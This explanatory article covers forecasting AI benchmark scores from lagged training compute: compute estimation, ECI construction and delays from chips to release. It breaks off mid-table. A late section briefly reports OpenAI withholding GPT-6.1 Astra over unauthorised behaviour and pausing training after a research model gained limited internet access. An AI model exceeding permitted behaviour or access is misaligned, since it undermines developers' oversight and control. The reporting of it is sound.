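# Forecasting AI benchmark scores from training compute with lagged indicators

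## Training compute, benchmark scores and the delay between them

Forecasting AI benchmark scores from training compute means estimating how well future AI systems will do on standard tests from the amount of computation used to train them. The method depends on the delay between companies buying chips and test scores appearing. During that time, companies install the chips in clusters, train models on them and release the models. If the delay stays roughly the same from one generation of models to the next, today's computing capacity can help forecasters estimate next year's scores. Economists have relied on similar delays since the 1930s, using leading indicators to anticipate recessions and recoveries.

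### Compute, loss and scores

Training a neural network means adjusting its many internal values, called parameters, until it does a task well. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). By convention it counts only the final training run, not the experiments before it. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains public databases of models, chips and benchmark results, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's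 Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The most direct effect of more training compute is a lower loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it did not see in training. Extra compute makes it possible to train a model with more parameters, on more text, or both. More parameters let the model represent more of the regularities in language, and more text gives it more of them to learn from. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict loss from model size and dataset size.

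People mostly want to know whether a model can answer questions or write working code, rather than what its loss is. They measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) points out that scaling laws do not predict benchmark scores directly. Forecasters therefore fit a further curve, typically S-shaped, from loss or compute to the score.

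Training compute and benchmark scores are fairly strongly linked. When Epoch AI compared models released up to early 2025, most of those trained with less than about 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 the rise was about 17 points, with much more scatter. The larger models also tend to be newer, so part of the gain probably comes from better methods.

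Better methods can raise scores even when a model is trained with much less compute. In the same data, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, from June 2024, gets 43% on GPQA Diamond and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gets 33%, although GPT-4 took about sixteen times as much compute by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Effective compute accounts for both compute and methods by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. The studies behind *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves roughly every 9 to 16 months.

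Post-training is harder to fit into this picture. It covers any training after the initial next-token stage, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning of this kind produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 81% on MATH Level 5 in September 2024, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a conventional model from the same month, scored 58%. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for o1, so it leaves that model out when calculating its slopes, and the rule of six operations per parameter per token ignores post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single estimated score per model, accelerated by 90%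 in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent. A forecaster who counted only next-token training could easily have missed the acceleration.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

In late summer 1937, as the US economy fell into a steep recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would best show when the recession would end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns answered in six weeks. *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (Moore, 1983) traces the first set of leading, coincident and lagging indicators to their report, published in May 1938.

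Burns and Mitchell (1946) gave a fuller statement in *Working Plans*, the opening chapter of *Measuring Business Cycles*. They defined a business cycle as expansions "at about the same time in many economic activities", followed by equally general contractions and revivals. The phrase "about the same time" allows some activities to turn before others, and they concluded that anyone studying cycles had to establish those leads and lags from the start.

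A leading indicator reaches its peaks and troughs before the economy does, a coincident indicator at about the same time, and a lagging indicator afterwards. Building permits lead because builders apply for them before they build. Payroll employment coincides, and consumer instalment debt lags. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Fell Further in February* reports that its index, which combines ten series including building permits, leads the economy by around seven months. In AI, chip orders and cluster construction are roughly equivalent to building permits. Model releases more or less coincide with benchmark scores, and revenue from the models presumably lags.

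Moore tested how stable such timings are on 21 indicators that he had sorted into the three groups in 1950, using data up to 1938. At the twelve turning points of the US economy between 1948 and 1975, 75% of the timings fell into the expected group, against 77% in the earlier record. The order of events was impressively stable, but the lengths of the leads and lags held up much less well. At peaks, the leading group turned on average 12 months ahead of the economy, where the record before 1938 implied 6, and the lead at individual peaks ranged from 6 to 21 months. This variation matters to a forecaster who needs a date as well as a direction. Even the order can change. Zarnowitz (1992) records in *Cyclical Indicators* that industrial production lagged at most business-cycle peaks between 1920 and 1937 but led at most of them between 1948 and 1981.

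Zarnowitz also distinguishes the indicator approach, in which forecasters watch for turning points, from the use of lagged series as explanatory variables in a regression. AI forecasting is closer to regression because its series have few peaks and troughs to match. Frontier training compute has grown throughout the period in which it has been tracked, and a frontier score series, which records the best score reached by each date, cannot fall.

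### The lag equation

The basic relation is

**S(t) = f(C(t − L))**

where S(t) is the score at time t, C is compute, L is the lag, and f is the curve that converts compute into a score. With L at 12 months, the score in December 2027 depends on compute in December 2026. L has no definite value until the forecaster says which compute series C is. Chips have to go into a cluster before anyone can train on them, so chip sales should have a longer lag than training runs do.

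Much of the published work on compute and scores has no lag term L because it pairs each model's score with the compute used to train that same model, so that S = f(C). Llama 3.1-405B, for example, is a single point at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 51% on GPQA Diamond, and that point would be the same if Meta had held the finished model back for a year. Epoch AI's slopes of 12 and 17 points come from this kind of pairing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same pairing in a regression that relates a model's training compute to its time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

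An analyst who pairs two calendar series has to estimate or assume the lag, L. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An analyst could compare that series with the best ECI score in each quarter, but many of the chips sold in a given quarter will train models that do not exist yet. L is also unknown for cluster capacity and for the largest training run under way at each date. However, dating each training run by the release of the resulting model removes most of the delay from the data, so an estimated lag near zero would be a product of the dating.

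Both exercises produce a graph of scores against compute, which is probably why people confuse them. A same-model fit can supply f, but it can't predict when a model of a given size will come out, which is necessary to forecast scores for a particular date.

### How far ahead observed compute reaches

Suppose L is 12 months and the forecaster is working at the end of December 2026. Forecasts for any month up to December 2027 need only compute that already exists. A forecast for June 2028 depends on compute in June 2027, so the forecaster has to predict that compute first. In general, a forecast h months ahead needs h − L months of projected compute if h is greater than L, and none otherwise.

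| Month of the forecast score | Compute required (L = 12 months) | Projection of compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | June 2026 | none |
| December 2027 | December 2026 | none |
| June 2028 | June 2027 | 6 months |
| December 2029 | December 2028 | 24 months |

Using lagged compute improves forecasts most when compute growth might change. For illustration, this example assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points to the benchmark score, and it ignores the ceiling at 100%. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year after December 2026, the next two years of growth add about 17 points to the forecast for December 2029. If growth drops to twofold a year, they add about 7. The forecasts for 2027 are the same in both cases because the compute behind them is already in place by December 2026.

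In practice, observed compute covers a period somewhat shorter than the lag L, because figures on chips and training runs come out late. With a three-month reporting delay, a twelve-month lag would leave nine months covered. Errors in f are still possible even when compute is observed, since a new training method can raise scores at any time without any change in C.

The lag L may also change over time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying its model. That period starts earlier than a lag measured from chip sales or training runs, so L may not lengthen with it. If it does, a lag measured on past models will be too short for future ones.

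### What published forecasts do instead

Most published forecasts don't use a lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how organisations such as Epoch AI and METR usually forecast by extrapolating trends in compute, efficiency and benchmark performance. The simplest version regresses the best score on the calendar date. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues extrapolated a similar trend three years ahead, to October 2028, and warned that the forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend. A line fitted to dates would keep rising at the same rate even if chip sales collapsed. Lagged compute is attractive mainly because it could show such a collapse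 before it affects scores.

It is less clear how much training compute improves a forecast that already uses release date when both are rising together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracted a dominant common factor from a set of benchmarks and measured how far its share of the common variance fell after adjustment for other variables. On the 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for release date lowered the share by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. This is weak evidence that compute adds little, because the paper's main estimate of the date effect, from a larger set of models, has a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7 points, and the test used each model's own compute, not a lagged series.

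Some studies pair inputs with AI progress by calendar date, but they generally assume the timing. *Power Couple?* (2026) pairs yearly AI investment in the United States, China and the European Union with scores on MMMU, a benchmark of questions that combine text and images, using three observations per region. In the theoretical model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of capability progress at each moment depends on the compute used for research at that moment, so the lag between compute and the pace of progress is zero. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a delay of one quarter between the sale of a chip and its operation, which is only one step on the way to a benchmark score.

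Searches of the literature up to late 2026 found no study that statistically estimates the lag from training compute to benchmark scores, though one may exist. The closest study found was *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026), which applies standard lead-lag tests to the electricity use of Irish data centres and Irish GDP. It used about 20 quarterly observations from after the pandemic, and its correlations gave mixed evidence about which series leads. Frontier scores since the first reasoning models cover even less time, about nine quarters by the end of 2026.

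## Building the compute series and the score series

To measure a lag, an analyst has to build one dated series for compute and another for scores. Developers disclose compute only in part, if at all. A single benchmark often stops being informative within a year or two, and each model has several dates that could be assigned to it. Some of the choices made in building the series can shift the measured lag by months.

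### Estimating training compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the number of training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B, the analyst can estimate training compute by counting six operations per parameter per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to calculate how the parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the analyst counts only those.

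If the developer describes its hardware instead, the estimate comes from the chips:

**training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. Suppose a developer says only that it trained a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips for 60 days. Each chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the cluster could have performed at most 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the next-token stage on these chips. At 25%, the estimated training compute is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the full range is 0.8 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

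Other unknowns widen the range. The same chips run about 50% faster if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu estimate utilisation for this stage at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders know little about it.

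The token method avoids these problems, so it is usually more accurate when both counts are public. Estimates from hardware figures alone are commonly off by up to a factor of two, and those from vaguer disclosures can be off by a factor of about three in either direction. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million, although part of that spread comes from uncertain chip prices.

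When frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a factor-of-two error in a compute estimate equals about five months of growth. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the fitted curve f would absorb the error and the lag would not change. Errors that differ between models, or grow as developers disclose less, affect the lag.

Developers disclose the least about frontier models. Epoch AI has noted that compute data are much scarcer for closed models (those whose parameters aren't released), especially recent ones. Few closed models released in 2026 have public compute estimates. A series that tracks the largest known training run can therefore flatten because developers have stopped disclosing compute, and on a graph this looks the same as a real slowdown.

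### Final runs or all research compute

A developer spends only part of its research and development (R&D) money on the final training run. The rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They took the totals for MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' stock-market filings, and the OpenAI figures from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

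| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo. Without it, the median estimate falls to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the Hailuo experiments. Each company's spending was matched to models released one quarter later. That lag is an assumption, so these figures aren't evidence of how long the lag is.

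Final-run compute and total R&D compute grow at the same rate only while the final run's share of the total stays constant. If the total triples and the share falls from 10% to 5%, final-run compute grows by only 50%. Something similar happened in 2025, when GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5, by the equivalent of about a year of progress at the frontier.

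Total R&D compute would probably predict scores better than final-run compute because it includes the experiments that lead to better methods, but no long series of it exists. Total spending on compute is easier to track. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. But these totals also include the cost of serving customers, and they understate growth in the number of operations when computing gets cheaper. For now, most analysts will have to use final-run compute and check it against spending.

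### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a certain range of ability. Epoch AI points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, and good and extremely good models both score 100%. The floor is often above zero, since random guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question. The ceiling can be below 100% if the answer key has errors. When models cluster near the ceiling, the benchmark is saturated, and the score series flattens regardless of how compute changes.

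The log-odds transform, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, partly undoes the flattening by stretching the scale near both ends.

| Score | Log-odds | Change from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.23 |

The log-odds transform magnifies noise along with progress. On a test with 200 questions, two lucky answers move the log-odds of a 95% score about as far as twelve would move those of a 50% score. The log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so the analyst has to replace those scores with slightly less extreme values.

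Scores need to be corrected for guessing before the transform. For a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) subtracts the guessing rate from the score, then divides by the ceiling minus the guessing rate. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 100%, where guessing yields 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%.

A score series should use the same test set-up throughout wherever possible, because differences in set-up could hide a year of progress. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Changing only the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On GPQA Diamond,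 one open model scored around 80% through some hosting companies and below 40% through others.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI gets around saturation by combining easy and hard tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues base it on a single formula:

**score = sigmoid(a(C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), is the S-shaped curve that reverses the log-odds transform. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. To score 95%, its capability must be 2.94 units above the difficulty if the slope is 1, but only 1.47 units above if the slope is 2, so steep benchmarks saturate quickly.

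Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The hard benchmark is then 2.94 units more difficult. If a newer model B scores 95% on the hard benchmark, it is 2.94 units more capable than A, even though nobody tested it on the easy one.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the unknown values together by least squares, which picks the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

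The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. For example, adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to zero. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula fits well where data are plentiful, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But a single number per model does not capture specialisation. Several Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues also think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have yet scored well on them. Epoch AI advises caution with values from before 2023.

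Because the scores are fitted jointly, new results can change the scores of old models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's score may shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again. Finding out what a forecaster could have seen in January 2025, for example, requires a copy of the data from that month.

Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index on 4 November 2026, when it published a Bayesian version. The original paper used least squares, which gives one best value for each quantity, and calculated error bars separately by checking how far a value could move before the fit became 5% worse. A Bayesian model produces a probability distribution over all the values together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* still describes a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives the benefits as better-justified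 uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

Direct comparison matters when two models have close scores. Before the revision, Epoch AI put o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. We can't work out from the overlap how likely it is that Gemini was the better model, because both estimates depend on the same benchmark difficulties. We can calculate that probability from a joint distribution of the two scores.

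Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the new version's results depend on what value replaces a perfect score. This is plausible because 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9. It would be unwise to join values from before and after the revision into one series, because a change in method could then be mistaken for a change in the models.

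### Dates and the frontier series

A series can date a model by the end of its training, its release, or its evaluation. The end of training is closest to when the compute was used, but developers rarely publish that date. Evaluation can come long after release. For example, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to models from December 2021, years before the index existed, so the dates of those calculations don't indicate when the capabilities arrived. Most series use release dates because they are public and fairly consistent. The measured lag then includes any time between the end of training and release.

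The next choice is which models count as the frontier. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways when it tested whether progress had accelerated:

- Record-setting models: only those that beat every earlier release.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- Daily best: the current record on every day, which stays flat until a new model beats it.
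- Interpolated daily best: the same records joined by straight lines.

The score series could use record-setting models, but a record can be partly due to luck, and more releases mean more chances of a lucky score. Using named releases reduces this problem, but makes the series depend on what companies decide to call a new model. It also leaves out xAI, whose Grok 4 had the largest known training run, so the largest value in the compute series would have no matching score.

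The frequency of releases distorts the daily best score. In an invented example, the best model inside the laboratories improves by one point a month for four years. Developers release their current best model every six months for the first two years and every month after that.

| Year | Releases | Average daily best | Rise on previous year | Average interpolated best | Rise on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
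| 1 | every 6 months | 103 | – | 106 | – |
| 2 | every 6 months | 115 | 12 | 118 | 12 |
| 3 | monthly | 129.5 | 14.5 | 130 | 12 |
| 4 | monthly | 141.5 | 12 | 142 | 12 |

Progress seems to speed up in year 3 only because the public record has caught up with the laboratories. The daily best lags the laboratories by an average of three months when releases come every six months, and by about two weeks when they come monthly, so a lag estimated on the first two years would be too long for the next two.

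Interpolation removes this effect, but the value on any day between two records then depends on the later record, which nobody knew at the time. Although this is fine for describing the past, it would give the forecaster information from the future in a backtest. The daily best is safer for backtests, provided the analyst checks whether releases have become more frequent.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

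A growth rate in points per year makes sense only if a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. This is true of degrees Celsius, since warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30, but no scale of AI capability is known to have this property. In the ECI, going from 5% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 50% to 95% or from 95% to 99.7%. These steps are equal because the ECI uses a sigmoid, and another curve that fitted the scores about as well could space the models differently.

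People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the score gaps between models partly reflect what the designers chose to build. The ECI can separate model capability from benchmark design only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted and stretched, and there is no strong reason why chess puzzles and programming tasks should follow the same curve.

The choice of scale can change how progress looks. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. On their conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons growing 7.6-fold a year. The same progress is therefore linear on their scale but exponential when measured in time horizons, and the data don't settle which scale better represents capability.

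If scores are only ordinal, we can use them to rank models but not to measure how much better one is than another. Rates of progress and claims of acceleration are then meaningless. We can still forecast dates, because the first model to beat GPT-5 is the first on any scale that keeps the order. We can also forecast a percentage on a particular benchmark, as long as we don't treat equal percentage-point gains as equal gains in ability. In S(t) = f(C(t − L)), stretching the scale of S changes f but not the true lag L.

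Estimating L from ordinal scores is harder. If compute and scores both keep rising and f can be any increasing curve, every value of L fits the data perfectly with some f. The analyst has to either assume a shape for f, which brings back the assumptions about intervals, or estimate f from other data, such as pairs of scores and compute for the same models. For example, suppose models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 50%. If the largest run reached that size in January and the best score reached 50% in September, the lag is eight months. This calculation doesn't require equal score intervals, but it does require training methods to have stayed the same.

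## Where the delays come from

The lag between compute and scores consists of several shorter delays, and its length depends on which stage it is measured from. Money spent on a new data centre may take two or three years to affect a benchmark score, while a training run already under way can affect one within months.

### Chips and data centres

A developer that needs little compute can rent it almost at once. Epoch AI's September 2025 lead-time analysis estimates how the wait grows with the size of the investment.

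| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rented chips | about zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | chips it buys | about 6 months |
| about $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| about $30 billion | a major upgrade to a chip factory | about 2 years |
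| about $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times are longer for bigger projects because they exhaust the existing supply, and the developer has to wait for more to be built. Rented chips are already running in a data centre. For a purchase of tens of thousands of chips, the developer has to join the chipmaker's queue. Hundreds of thousands of chips often need a new building, and a site that draws more than a gigawatt may need its own power plant. At the largest scale, the chip factories are too small. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, made one to two million H100s in 2024, while an investment of $300 billion could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips.

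Between the second row and the last, investment rises about 1,700-fold (using the middle of the range) and the lead time rises by about four years. That is roughly 1.2 years for every tenfold increase in investment, close to Epoch AI's best guess of a year. Later in the same analysis, Epoch AI uses eight months and treats four months as plausible, so this slope is a rough estimate.

Individual projects differ a lot from these figures. xAI finished its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four to five years. The data-centre company Crusoe planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts about two years after construction began. Companies build large sites in phases, so a developer can sometimes start training before the last building is finished.

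The wait for chips also changes with supply. Epoch AI's six-month figure is based on cases such as Meta's purchase of 10,000 A100 chips for a research cluster. A 2026 podcast episode, SuperDataScience's *PT992 Transcript*, put lead times for Nvidia's data-centre chips at 36 to 52 weeks. A podcast is weak evidence, but a longer wait is plausible when demand is growing this fast. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also slow the expansion of data centres, though it probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute.

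Long lead times may slow spending as well as delay its results. Epoch AI expects investors to check what each generation of models earns before they fund a larger one. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that it would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if that growth rate held, but only around 2035 if lead times lengthened. The calculation assumes that investors wait for returns, and so far they don't seem to be waiting long. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated the industry's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year.

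A developer can skip construction by taking over existing compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world total because their revenue and funding let them buy a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the total, they will have to wait for new chips and buildings. The lag from spending to scores could then lengthen by about a year, even if chips and buildings take no longer to produce.

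### How long training runs last

Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models grew about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 models released after 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out.

A longer run lets a developer use more compute without buying more chips. But the developer largely commits to its chips and methods at the start, and better ones appear while the run continues. Suppose the developer has a fixed finish date, the run lasts d years, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. The effective compute of the run is then proportional to

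**d × e^(−gd)**

The first factor, d, is the gain from running for longer. The second is the loss from starting earlier, with worse chips and methods. The product is greatest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 and the best duration is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If methods improved only twofold a year, the best duration would be 12 months.

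On current trends, frontier runs reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is soft because, in the formula above, six-month and twelve-month runs both achieve 94% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run. A developer with another reason to train for a year would therefore lose little effective compute.

Working back from May 2027, with run length growing 1.4-fold a year, gives a typical frontier run of about four months at the start of 2025 and about seven and a half at the end of 2026. Longer runs alone would have added three and a half months to a lag counted from the start of training. The lag should stop growing when runs stop getting longer.

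Growth in training compute may slow at the same time. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. At more recent rates, with duration growing 1.4-fold and compute fivefold, the share is closer to a fifth. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster or spread each run over more clusters.

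### From a trained model to a published score

After next-token training, the developer still has to post-train the model, test it and prepare the release. The date of the newest training data can put an upper bound on how long these stages took. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, lists a knowledge cutoff (roughly the date of the newest training data) of 18 May 2026 and a release date of 17 November. If the newest data was used in next-token training, that training ended no earlier than 18 May, so the later stages took at most six months, and perhaps much less.

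Developers sometimes post-train an existing model again and release the result under a new version number. Its benchmark score may go up without any new pretraining compute. An analyst who matched that score to the latest cluster would measure a false lag between the two.

Evaluation usually adds the least time, because developers publish some scores themselves on the day of release. For example, OpenAI reported on release day that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Independent evaluators generally have to wait for access before they can run their tests, but that wait could shrink or disappear. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has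 given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models, which could let them test a model before the public can use it.

### The slower route through experiments

Compute also raises scores indirectly, because some experiments outside the final training run lead to better methods. A developer short of compute has to run fewer or smaller experiments, and Epoch AI points out that this makes new training methods harder to find. The effect appears in the scores of later models.

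Researchers try a new idea on small models and then check that it still helps on larger ones, because a method that works at small scale can fail at large scale. The idea then has to wait for the next main training run. Literature searches found no published estimate of the total delay, so the following figures are only an illustration. If the developer starts a main run every six months, the average idea waits three months for one. If the first experiments take three months and the larger tests take two, training starts an average of eight months after the experiments began. An improvement to post-training could reach users faster, since the developer can apply it to a model it has already trained.

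The experiments run in any one quarter will therefore affect scores through several models over a long period, which a single L in S(t) = f(C(t − L)) can't represent. A single lag works best for the direct route, from a training run to the score of the model it produces.

AI systems now do some of this research, so each generation depends on the one before in a new way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research future ones. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A two-week wait adds little to a lag of a year or more, but three months in every generation would be noticeable.

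### Release as a decision

A developer can delay releasing a finished model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A series based on release dates would show Mythos's capabilities arriving four months later than they could have.

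OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after that announcement. No released model corresponds directly to the compute OpenAI spent on post-training GPT-6.1, though some of the work may have gone into GPT-6.2.

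When a developer restricts a release, the analyst has to choose which date to count as the release date. The choice would matter for a model that stayed with selected customers for months, but it hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to open to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

Developers also paused training in 2026. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models in September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of next-token training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's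 *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay is meant to give it time to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of the dozens it had already moved from teams that included reinforcement learning and next-token training. Having fewer people on those teams could also slow the development of new methods.

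Anthropic postponed the training of its next model and, in a separate decision, paused the general release of some new models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, though Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of its latest model. Postponing training lengthens a lag counted from the completion of a cluster, because the chips are available before the run begins, but it doesn't affect a lag counted from the start of training. Pausing releases lengthens both lags.

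Outsiders can't verify the six-week delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches raises this objection but still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Any effect of the postponement on scores would appear in 2027, when the model would otherwise have come out.

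Policy could make such delays longer and more common. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. He proposes a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models they consider too dangerous. A forecaster can't infer the length of such a delay from past releases.

### Adding up the chain

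The range for each stage in the table below is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a statistical interval. Developers can order chips while they build a data centre, so the two waits overlap and only the longer one delays a project.

| Stage | Months | Basis |
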